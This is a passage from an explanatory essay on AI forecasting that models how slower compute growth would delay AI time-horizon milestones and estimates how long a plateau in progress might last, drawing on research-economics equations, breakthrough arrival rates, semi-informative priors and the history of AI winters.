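The product *AC* is effective compute, and *F* is a smooth function that maps it to a time horizon. An algorithm that makes training twice as efficient therefore has the same effect as doubling the compute.

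For the source of better algorithms, Whitfill and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of research, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

*E* is experimental compute, the calculations that researchers spend on trying out ideas. The exponent λ sets how much additional progress comes from additional experiments, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* makes the equation easier to read, because the growth rate of *A* turns out to be proportional to *E*<sup>λ</sup>/*A*<sup>β</sup>. Every improvement raises *A* and makes the next percentage gain harder, so researchers need ever more experiments to keep up the same pace. When experimental compute grows steadily, the two effects settle into a balance. With *g* for the exponential growth rate of each quantity, the balance is

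$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

If experimental compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast. If it stops growing, algorithmic progress gradually fades away.

The last step combines the two equations. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. The horizon then grows at γ times the combined growth rate of training compute and algorithms. If developers also keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both parts grow at the rate *g* of the total, and

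$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

The 1 in the brackets represents the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β represents the indirect effect of more experiments. If γ, λ and β stay constant, the time horizon's growth is a fixed multiple of compute growth.

The paper infers from two trends that γ has been constant. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for research and training, excluding compute used to serve customers, grew at a steady exponential rate. The paper reconstructs the compute figures from Epoch AI's data and the tax returns OpenAI filed as a nonprofit. If both growth rates are constant, so is their ratio. But the forecast requires the ratio to stay the same for much larger models than any in the data.

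Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their research equation because they assume that compute limits algorithmic progress more than people do. This assumption also rules out a large speed-up from AI systems that do research themselves. An appendix adds staff to the equation, with a weight of about two-thirds, compared with one-third for compute. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, the growth of the time horizon would fall by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because compute was growing much faster than staff and also acts directly through training. It would disappear if hiring slowed along with compute, which Whitfill and colleagues consider plausible because the same investors pay for both.

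### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, a graph of time horizon against training compute for models that share the same algorithms should be a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for every family of models. Testing this doesn't require knowing anything about OpenAI.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose models differ in size but were trained in almost the same way. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated Qwen's horizons from its scores on other benchmarks. They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope accounted for about 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for those starting levels (R² = 0.906).

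The largest models fell somewhat short of the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same text, so the smaller ones had far more text per parameter than is efficient. Moving to a larger model therefore brought an extra gain from more efficient training, which shrank as the models got larger. Correcting for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss raised R² to 0.949.

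The adjusted slope is about 0.454, so ten times as much training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. The appendix on staff cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With that estimate, the time horizon should grow 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89 times as fast as compute. As a rough check on the whole model, OpenAI's horizon and compute did grow at nearly the same rate.

This is reasonable support for the link between training compute and time horizon, but the paper doesn't call it decisive, since it rests on two families and other models would also predict a constant slope. It provides no evidence about the research equation. Algorithms are fixed within each family, so the test can't show whether researchers with less compute for experiments would have found fewer improvements. The paper's estimate of algorithmic progress, a 3.5-fold gain in efficiency per year, is also very uncertain, with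 a 95 percent confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

### How late the milestones would be

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* had reported, and assumed that spending would then keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute would grow at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the old trend suggests.

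Higher reliability means a longer delay because a given model can only do shorter tasks reliably. When it completes day-long tasks half the time, it may manage only tasks of an hour or two 80 percent of the time. The one-month milestone at 80 percent is therefore further away when the slowdown begins, and AI has to cover more of the distance at the lower speed. Suppose progress slows abruptly by a factor of *k*, and that a milestone was due *x* years after that moment. It now takes *kx* years, so

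$$\text{delay} = (k-1)\,x$$

If progress slows to a third of its old speed, a milestone due one year into the slowdown arrives two years late, and one due three years in arrives six years late. A milestone that AI reaches before the slowdown isn't delayed. Harder milestones are delayed more because the slowdown in this forecast never ends, so a seven-year delay doesn't mean that the plateau lasts seven years.

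The delays could be longer if the shortfall among the largest Llama and Qwen models reflects a real decline in returns. The paper's appendix tests a version of the model in which γ falls as compute increases. This version fits the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and forecasts a delay of seven years instead of two for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability. The paper treats its main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish and an upper bound if they increase.

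### What happened to the forecast in 2026

Time horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month doubling time behind the forecast. Starting from the September 2026 horizons that 80,000 Hours reports, 16 hours at 50 percent reliability and three at 80 percent, and counting a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000, AI would reach the next milestones on the following dates if no slowdown intervened:

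| Milestone | Doublings still needed | Date if each takes four months | Date if each takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month at 50% | 3.4 | autumn 2027 | autumn 2028 |
| One month at 80% | 5.8 | summer 2028 | early 2030 |
| One year at 50% | 7.0 | early 2029 | autumn 2030 |
| One year at 80% | 9.4 | late 2029 | early 2032 |

At the recent pace, AI would reach both one-month milestones before the end of 2028, so a slowdown that began in 2029 would delay only harder milestones. Under the proportional rule, a drop from fourfold to 1.5-fold compute growth would slow progress by a factor of 3.4. If that happened at the start of 2029, AI would reach 80 percent reliability on year-long tasks about two years late, near the end of 2031.

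Single measurements are too noisy to show how far AI has moved from the old trend. Lee gives GPT-5 a horizon of three hours in August 2025. At a seven-month doubling time, that would have grown to about 5.4 hours by February 2026, just inside METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Other measures give stronger evidence of acceleration. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted unseen data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models were responsible for it.

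This is a problem for the model's premises as well as its dates. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four raises the growth rate by 75 percent. Under the proportional rule, compute growth would also have had to rise by 75 percent, from fourfold a year to about elevenfold. 80,000 Hours estimates that total AI compute has recently grown only threefold a year. Reasoning training seems to have raised the return on compute, which the model treats as fixed. The model is therefore better suited to estimating the pace of progress during a slowdown than to predicting when a new source of progress would end it.

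### How much algorithmic progress depends on compute

The proportional rule would also be too pessimistic if researchers could keep improving algorithms without more compute. Recent evidence on this is mixed.

Many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls them scale-dependent and measures them by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an algorithm reduces the compute needed for a given performance. A scale-dependent algorithm might save little compute in a small experiment but most of the compute in the largest training run, whereas a scale-independent one that saves half the compute in the experiment also saves half in the large run.

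The best example is the transformer, which replaced an older network design called the LSTM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper that Forethought reviews, reports that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, about 28 times at 10<sup>17</sup>, and an estimated 91 times at the scale of the first transformer models in 2017. DeepMind's Chinchilla method of dividing compute between model size and training text makes almost no difference at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but gives at least a tenfold gain at the scale of frontier models. Smaller refinements to the transformer helped much less. The gains measured for each one separately multiply to 3.5-fold, but all of them together gave only 1.3-fold.

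The paper estimates that pretraining algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, as compute grew. If the largest training runs had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the same algorithms would have given only a 155-fold gain. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven, and most of that gain would have come from the switch to the transformer. Without another change of that size, algorithmic progress at a fixed scale would have been far slower still.

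In Whitfill and colleagues' research equation, compute affects how many improvements researchers can discover. The 155-fold figure instead assumes that researchers discover the same improvements on schedule but can use them only in small training runs. Slower compute growth would probably both slow discovery and keep training runs smaller. Forethought adds that large experiments make scale-dependent ideas easier to recognise, since even a badly built transformer easily beats an LSTM at today's scale.

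The Llama and Qwen test appears to contradict this, because a common slope means one family's advantage over the other stays about the same at every scale. But both are transformer families from the same period, and neither includes a change as large as the move from LSTMs to transformers. The comparison is probably too narrow to show whether the gains from such changes depend on scale.

Forethought is cautious about extending the historical result. Nobody has measured how the gains from RLVR vary with scale. They probably do depend on scale, because a model must already solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and RLVR on small models levels off much earlier. The past may also be a poor guide to the future, because larger runs may make possible improvements that small ones could not reveal. If there are many such improvements, researchers could make rapid progress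 even after compute stopped growing.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the correction is small if companies measure algorithmic progress by comparing methods every few months, as he thinks they do. Compute that grows fourfold a year rises by only about 40 percent in three months, so very little of the measured gain can come from the change of scale. A comparison between 2017 and 2025, by contrast, includes all the effects of an enormous change of scale. Davidson's conclusion depends on a guess about company practice, and he asks companies to publish the data that would settle it.

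Anthropic's figures are the main evidence that algorithms can advance without much larger training runs. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He disclosed that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a figure that includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov replies there that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. He guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

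If Nesov is right about Opus 4.6, it was trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, five times as much compute as GPT-4. With the slope from the Llama and Qwen test, that would have slightly more than doubled the time horizon, but the horizon rose 180-fold, from 4 minutes to 12 hours. By this rough calculation, algorithms would have had to become about 19,000 times as efficient in under three years, or nearly 30-fold a year, to account for the rest of the increase. Even with a horizon of five hours, the low end of METR's interval, the efficiency gain would be 15-fold a year, over four times the rate that Whitfill and colleagues estimate.

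A large part of this gain probably came from reasoning training and longer thinking, and the slope measured on older models may no longer apply. Earlier Claude models, like OpenAI's first reasoning models, improved without any real change in pretraining loss. For example, IT之家 reports that the score on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

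Algorithmic progress could still depend on compute, because Kaplan's figures cover only the final training of models and not the experiments that came before. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of a company's research and training compute, based on Epoch AI's finding that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. A company could therefore keep its training runs about the same size for years while its experimental compute multiplied. The research equation would then predict rapid algorithmic progress, but a shortage of compute could still slow it. Kaplan himself considers compute perhaps the most important input to AI research.

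Anthropic may also not be typical. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. OpenAI credits the steep fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, with some help from automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Kaplan's figures are therefore only weak evidence that researchers could keep up their pace without more chips.

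### How long two years of progress would take

80,000 Hours also assumes that slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress, and treats the research workforce as a second constraint. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. If steady progress requires the number of researchers to double every one to three years, companies will eventually run out of qualified people. 80,000 Hours expects this shortage to start slowing workforce growth in the early 2030s, a few years after compute growth slows.

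If workforce growth slowed dramatically as well, 80,000 Hours expects two years' worth of progress to take five to seven years instead of three to five. The equations of Whitfill and colleagues give similar results for a drop in compute growth from three- or fourfold a year to 1.5-fold:

| What slows | 80,000 Hours' estimate | Result from the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, while staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year | 3–5 years | 4.2–5.1 years |
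| Compute and staff, in the same proportion | 5–7 years | 5.4–6.8 years |

80,000 Hours' rounded figures are consistent with a worked-out model, partly because both approaches make algorithmic progress depend on compute and researchers. If companies ran short of chips around 2029 and of researchers a few years later, progress would slow in two steps and would not reach the slower pace until the 2030s.

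### The delay before a slowdown shows

Whitfill and colleagues assume for simplicity that the time horizon responds to compute immediately, but they acknowledge that companies need time to turn new chips into better algorithms and finished models. A commenter on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032.

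The commenter's first reason was that companies need time to learn how to use much larger systems, which means building the infrastructure, finding the data and avoiding mistakes that ruin a training run. When the systems stop growing, developers can still catch up on this work. The second was that researchers don't run out of ideas as soon as their budget stops rising. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed, partly because companies would learn to make better use of the people and chips they already had.

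The research equation suggests a faster decline. If experimental compute stops growing when algorithms are improving at the rate *g*<sub>0</sub>, their rate of improvement after *t* years is

$$g_A(t) = \frac{g_0}{1 + \beta g_0 t}$$

The rate of algorithmic progress halves after 1/(β*g*<sub>0</sub>) years. With the paper's estimate of a 3.5-fold gain per year, *g*<sub>0</sub> is about 1.25, so a β of 1 gives a halving time of about ten months. The commenter's halving time of two to three years would require a β between about 0.27 and 0.4, meaning that ideas get harder to find much more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues state that algorithmic progress adjusts to a change in compute growth with a half-life of months, which fits a β near 1 better.

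Their equation leaves out how companies could adapt, so it probably overstates the speed of the decline. But it also covers only algorithmic progress. With λ/β at 0.95, about half of the eventual slowdown comes directly from slower growth in training compute, and this half would show as soon as developers released models from training runs that had grown less than usual. The full slowdown could therefore plausibly take two to three years to appear, but part of it could appear earlier.

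If compute growth slowed in 2029 and a new technique restored the old pace of AI progress in 2032, there would be no visible plateau if progress took three years to respond to the compute slowdown. With a one-year lag, the plateau would be visible for two years, from 2030 to 2032.

Anthropic provides a small real example of a training delay. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller experiments are continuing, and Amodei expects them to offset some of the delay but by no means all, according to *OpenAI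 and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a much smaller effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. In its model, a six-week pause in pretraining delays them by a median of two to three days, about 6 percent of the pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers this a slight underestimate. The two assessments can both be right because Amodei was concerned about Anthropic's position relative to its competitors, and a company can fall weeks behind in releasing a model even if the field as a whole loses only days.

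In the same model, restrictions on research cause longer delays. Anthropic has also agreed to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if the company continued this practice while AI took over its research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

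These estimates can't be scaled up to a plateau lasting years, because they come from a model in which AI speeds up its own development, an effect Whitfill and colleagues exclude. They do suggest that the timing of a single training run matters much less than the pace of research between runs. During its pause, Anthropic keeps its chips and can continue smaller experiments, but under lasting slow compute growth, researchers would fall further below the old trend every year in the compute they have for both experiments and training.

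## How often new techniques arrive

A plateau in returns lasts until researchers find a better use for their compute. Nobody can predict when a particular discovery will happen, so forecasters estimate an arrival rate, the chance per year that researchers discover a technique that yields a gain of a stated size. From this rate they work out how long the search is likely to take, which is *s* in the formula for a plateau's length, *D* = *s* + *p* − *l*.

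### A constant rate

The simplest model gives every year the same chance of a discovery, however long researchers have already been looking. If discoveries come once every *m* years on average, the probability that researchers are still searching after *t* years is

$$P(t) = e^{-t/m}$$

This probability falls to one half at the median wait, which is *m* ln 2, or about 0.69*m*. The wait exceeds 2.3*m* in one case in ten.

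80,000 Hours gives a rate of one new driver of progress every one or two years and one fundamental advance about every ten. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, guessed in July 2025 that each year brought about an 8 percent chance of a breakthrough leading to superhuman coders, AI systems that program better and faster than the best human engineers. He thought the coders would follow within a year or two, once developers had scaled up and refined the new method. His candidates for the breakthrough included models that keep learning while in use and models that reason in their internal numbers instead of in written words.

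| What has to arrive | Median wait in years | 90th percentile | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new driver, at one a year | 0.7 | 2.3 | 99% |
| A new driver, at one every two years | 1.4 | 4.6 | 92% |
| A fundamental advance, at one every ten years | 6.9 | 23 | 39% |
| Kokotajlo's breakthrough, at 8% a year | 8.3 | 28 | 34% |
| Two fundamental advances, one after the other | 16.8 | 39 | 9% |

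The last row assumes that researchers can't start on the second advance until they have the first. If they could look for both at once, and each took ten years on average to find, the median wait for both would be about 12 years.

These waits are measured from the day the search begins, which may be well before progress slows. Suppose researchers see diminishing returns coming two years ahead. At a rate of one new driver every two years, they have a 63 percent chance of finding a replacement before the slowdown starts. For a fundamental advance, the chance is only 18 percent. An early start is therefore much more likely to prevent a short plateau than a long one.

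### How large an advance is needed

One fundamental advance every ten years is equivalent to a 9.5 percent chance each year, so Kokotajlo and 80,000 Hours nearly agree about how often large breakthroughs happen. Someone who expects a one-year plateau and someone who expects a seven-year plateau may accept the same rates but disagree about which row of the table applies.

The wait for a new technique depends on why returns fell. If reinforcement learning on checkable problems stopped paying off, another way of generating practice tasks might be enough, and researchers seem to find advances of that size quickly. 80,000 Hours also describes a harder case, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for in December 2025. In this case, AI can't learn most jobs until it can learn continually and from far fewer examples, which will take a bigger breakthrough. 80,000 Hours thinks more pretraining and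 longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) might be enough without one. Nobody knows yet whether the bigger breakthrough is needed, and the answer changes the median wait by a factor of five to ten.

Kokotajlo's figure also counts only techniques that would lead to superhuman coders in two years. A technique that merely restored the earlier pace of progress would end a plateau too, and should be easier to find, so 8.3 years is probably too long an estimate of the search time. But another participant in the same discussion doubted that developers could build a new architecture into frontier models quickly, and put the chance near 0.3 percent a year for 2025 to 2027. Over three years that comes to 1 percent, compared with 22 percent on Kokotajlo's guess. Both figures were intuitions, and neither participant derived a number from data in the exchange.

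The size of the missing advances affects both how long the wait is and how predictable it is. Suppose the expected search time is ten years, whether researchers need one large advance or ten small ones that take a year each on average.

| What is missing | Median wait in years | 90th percentile | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large advance | 6.9 | 23 | 26% |
| Ten small advances in sequence | 9.7 | 14 | 0.1% |

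Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over ten small steps, but not over one large step, so a plateau that depends on one large step is quite likely to end either very early or very late. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of AI research that speeds itself up. In its illustration, the takeoff takes 16.65 months if progress consists of countless tiny ideas. If progress consists of a few large ideas, the timing varies more, with a long tail of late dates and a 14 to 20 percent chance that the takeoff is complete within a year. Whether large ideas make an early date more likely depends on how the model is calibrated, but the wider spread does not.

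### When the rate changes

A constant rate is hard to defend when the number of people searching keeps changing. One commenter put this objection to Kokotajlo in 2025 and proposed an equation:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = -c\,N\,P$$

*P* is the probability that nobody has found the breakthrough yet. *N* is the effective amount of research, meaning the number of researchers multiplied by whatever their tools add to their productivity, and *c* is a constant that reflects how difficult the breakthrough is. The solution is

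$$P(t) = \exp\left(-c\int_0^t N(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral is the total number of researcher-years since the search began, so the chance of success depends on accumulated work rather than elapsed time. In the commenter's example, a company with 1,000 researchers has an 8 percent chance of success per year, so the breakthrough takes 12,500 researcher-years on average. A company that never grew would need 12.5 years to do that much work. The commenter thought a growing company would need five or six years at most. It would need about four if its staff grew 1.6-fold a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues found at OpenAI.

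Another participant replied that Kokotajlo had presumably estimated *c* from the number of breakthroughs per researcher-year so far, but agreed that 8 percent seemed low given how many people were joining the field.

According to 80,000 Hours, the number of machine learning papers published per year has doubled roughly every two years, a 32-fold increase in a decade. If *c* in the equation were constant and research had grown in line with papers, fundamental advances would now arrive 32 times as often as they did ten years ago. They aren't arriving that much more often, so each one must now take much more work.

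*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same debate among economists. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 theory, innovations arrive at random, at a rate that depends on research spending but not on the existing stock of ideas. In later theories, including the research equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, the rate can fall as ideas get harder to find. The later theories fit the evidence better, since research productivity across the economy has halved about every 13 years.

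If growth in the number of researchers has roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, the arrival rate would look constant while the workforce kept growing and start to fall when that growth stopped. 80,000 Hours forecasts further new drivers if compute and research talent keep rising, but expects both to grow more slowly by the early 2030s. The published rates therefore come from a period of growth that a plateau in compute would end.

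The effect could be small or very large. The following table starts from one fundamental advance every ten years and changes the rate in different ways:

| What happens to the arrival rate | Median wait in years | Chance within ten years | Chance of ever arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| It grows 1.6-fold a year | 3.1 | nearly 100% | 100% |
| It stays constant | 6.9 | 63% | 100% |
| It halves every 13 years | 8.7 | 54% | 85% |
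| It falls by 10% a year | 12.4 | 46% | 61% |
| It halves every three years | – | 32% | 35% |

The commenter assumes that the rate grows, with a workforce that expands like OpenAI's and ideas that never get harder to find. If AI ideas get harder to find only as fast as ideas in the wider economy, the rate at which a workforce of constant size finds new techniques halves every 13 years. The much more pessimistic three-year halving time applies if steady progress requires the workforce to double at least every three years, as 80,000 Hours thinks it might. A workforce that stopped growing would then find new techniques half as often within three years, and would have a less than even chance of ever making the next fundamental advance.

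If funding dried up, the rate of new techniques could fall by about 10 percent a year even without ideas getting harder to find. 80,000 Hours describes how funding might dry up: AI companies automate the tasks whose results a computer can check, make little progress on the rest, and run out of new things to sell. Revenue stops growing, free models catch up and push prices down, and investors have less reason to pay for research. The plateau would then reduce the effort to find new techniques, even though it makes them valuable. A recession or a war over Taiwan could have a similar effect.

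The table's final column shouldn't be taken literally, because no decline in research lasts forever. Funding recovers, and people who couldn't find a job in AI during a slump may find one later. AI systems could also do some of the research, which would raise *N* without any hiring. But the table shows that the direction of research funding could affect the wait for a large advance as much as the initial rate does.

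### Not knowing the rate

Even if the arrival rate is constant, forecasters don't know what it is, and this alone makes very long waits more likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally probable that a plateau would end with the next new driver, at one every 18 months, or that it would take a fundamental advance, at one every ten years. Then

$$P(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-t/1.5} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-t/10}$$

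The median wait is 2.3 years, but the 90th percentile is 16 years, about twice what a single constant rate with the same median would give.

The forecast also gets worse the longer the plateau lasts. If three years pass without a solution, the probability that the plateau requires a fundamental advance rises from 50 to 85 percent, because if a new driver were enough, researchers would probably have found one by then. The median further wait would then be 5.3 years. If the rate of discovery were known and constant, the expected further wait would be the same after three years as on the first day. Because the rate is unknown, each year without a solution makes a low rate more likely and lengthens the expected wait.

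### Counting insights

Two older AGI forecasting models start from this ignorance. The Median Group, a small research organisation, published the simpler one in 2018. The group listed the insights behind modern AI, going back to Han dynasty China, and assumed that AGI would require a certain number more. It defined an insight as an advance in understanding that makes a system more capable without using more resources. The model deliberately leaves out gains from additional compute.

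Epoch AI describes how the model turns the list into a forecast. The Median Group counted discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. The total number of insights that AGI requires is unknown, so the model draws it from a Pareto distribution, a curve with a very long tail. The chance that AGI needs more than *x* times the insights found so far is *x*<sup>−α</sup>, where a small α means that very large totals are plausible. If insights keep accumulating at a steady pace, the probability of still waiting after *t* years is

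$$P(t) = \left(1 + \frac{t}{T}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

Here *T* is the time it took to accumulate the existing insights, which is 73 years if counted from 1945 to 2018. Epoch AI lists a 4 percent probability of AGI by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 15 percent by 2100, and an α of about 0.23 reproduces these figures to within about a percentage point. The median date is after the year 3000. With this α, doubling the number of insights since 1945 would have only a 15 percent chance of being enough for AGI.

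So the late dates come mostly from the assumed distribution rather than the list of discoveries. Epoch AI also questions the straight line, which would be too optimistic if researchers had already found the easy insights and too pessimistic if growing investment sped up discovery. When Epoch AI's staff divided their trust among five models of AI timelines, they gave this one 3 percent.

The model is more useful for thinking about plateaus than that score suggests, because it separates how often insights arrive from how many are missing. If a forecaster counts smaller discoveries as insights, insights arrive more often, but more of them are needed. Even if an LSTM-sized discovery arrived every year or two, a forecaster could tell very little about when a plateau would end without also knowing that one such discovery was enough.

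### Semi-informative priors

In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had learned each year only what resources were going into AI research and that AGI had not arrived. He defines AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research is usually dated from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop.

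The report begins with a rule devised by the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* trials without success, the probability of success in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). After 64 years without AGI, that probability is 1/66, which gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

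Davidson rejects this result because of what the rule implies about the past. Before any evidence comes in, Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, the scientists at Dartmouth would have had to expect AGI within ten years with 91 percent probability. Davidson therefore replaces the rule's fixed assumptions with four inputs that the forecaster chooses:

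- the first-trial probability *f*, meaning the chance of success at the very start;
- the number of virtual successes *v*, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds that initial belief;
- the date from which failures count as evidence;
- the definition of a trial.

After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next trial becomes

$$\frac{v}{v/f + n}$$

In an example from Epoch AI, the initial chance of success is 1 in 100. After 100 failures, a forecaster who started with one virtual success lowers that chance to 1 in 200, while a forecaster who started with ten lowers it only to 1 in 110.

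The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson estimates it from comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. Davidson prefers a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 per year. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4 percent. A long record of failure is therefore weak evidence against success soon if there was little reason to expect quick success at the start.

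Changing the definition of a trial raises the estimate. The central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is 8 percent if a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, and 15 percent if it is a 1 percent increase in the compute used for the largest AI system. Davidson expected both quantities to grow fast, so more trials would occur in the same number of years. A weighted average of all versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, gives 8 percent, and other plausible inputs give 1 to 18 percent.

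Davidson deliberately designed the framework to leave out what AI systems can do. He named this as a weakness that made its near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. After the progress since then, the omission is a reason to think those probabilities are too low, and Davidson's numbers are out of date as forecasts of AGI.

The method still works for plateaus, and it gives longer waits than a constant rate. For a fundamental advance with an initial chance of 1 in 10 per year and one virtual success, the chance of still waiting after *t* years is 9/(9 + *t*). The median wait is therefore nine years, compared with seven at a constant rate, and the 90th percentile is 81 years, compared with 23. After five years without an advance, the chance for the next year has fallen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 15. A single virtual success implies very little confidence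 in the initial rate, probably less than the record of AI research justifies, so 81 years should be treated as an upper extreme.

Counting trials by compute also shows how a plateau in compute could prolong itself by slowing the search for new techniques. When the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, their compute increases by 1 percent about 139 times a year. When they grow 1.5-fold, it does so about 41 times. If discoveries depend on growth in compute, a search that would have taken two years at the faster rate would take almost seven at the slower one.

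### What the history of AI suggests

AI research has been through two long slumps, known as AI winters. Historians disagree about the exact dates, but usually place the first from about 1974 to 1980. Early programs had solved small puzzles but failed on realistic problems, where the number of possibilities to search grew too fast for the computers of the time. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British government a scathing review of the field, and the government then withdrew most of its support. The American defence research agency DARPA also cut funding for open-ended AI research. Funding returned around 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by human specialists.

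The second winter lasted from about 1987 to 1993. Expert systems turned out to be expensive to maintain and unreliable in cases their rules didn't cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations became as good and much cheaper. DARPA cut AI funding again, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, launched in 1982, ended without achieving its main aims.

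Neural networks took longer to become dominant. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections couldn't learn some very simple distinctions, and interest faded. In 1986 a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a practical way to train several layers. But neural networks became dominant in the field only after 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, won a major competition by a wide margin. Lu and colleagues describe neural network research as a minority programme that the field had largely discarded.

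These episodes fit the slower of the two published rates better. If new techniques had arrived every two years, a six-year gap would have had a 5 percent chance, and two such gaps would be very surprising. At one fundamental advance every ten years, the chance of a six-year gap is 55 percent. The 26-year gap from 1986 to 2012 is also plausible at the slower rate. Any given gap has only a 7 percent chance of being that long, but AI research is 70 years old and should have had about seven gaps, so the chance that at least one lasts 26 years is about 40 percent.

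Researchers had the ideas for at least part of that time, though. 80,000 Hours attributes deep learning to insights from the 1970s and 1980s that became effective once huge amounts of data and computing power were available. AlexNet's developers trained it on more than a million labelled images with two graphics chips designed for video games, which nobody could have done in 1986. The 26-year gap was therefore mostly a wait for compute and only partly a search for a technique. Old ideas could become practical in the same way during a future plateau if it came from falling returns while compute kept growing, but they would stay impractical for longer if compute itself plateaued.

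The AI winters are also an uncertain guide to what a funding shortage would do now. AI research then depended on a few government agencies, so a small number of officials could cut off most of its money. Frontier AI companies now have revenue from customers, but they also need far more money to keep going, and no agency could replace it.

### What counts as a breakthrough

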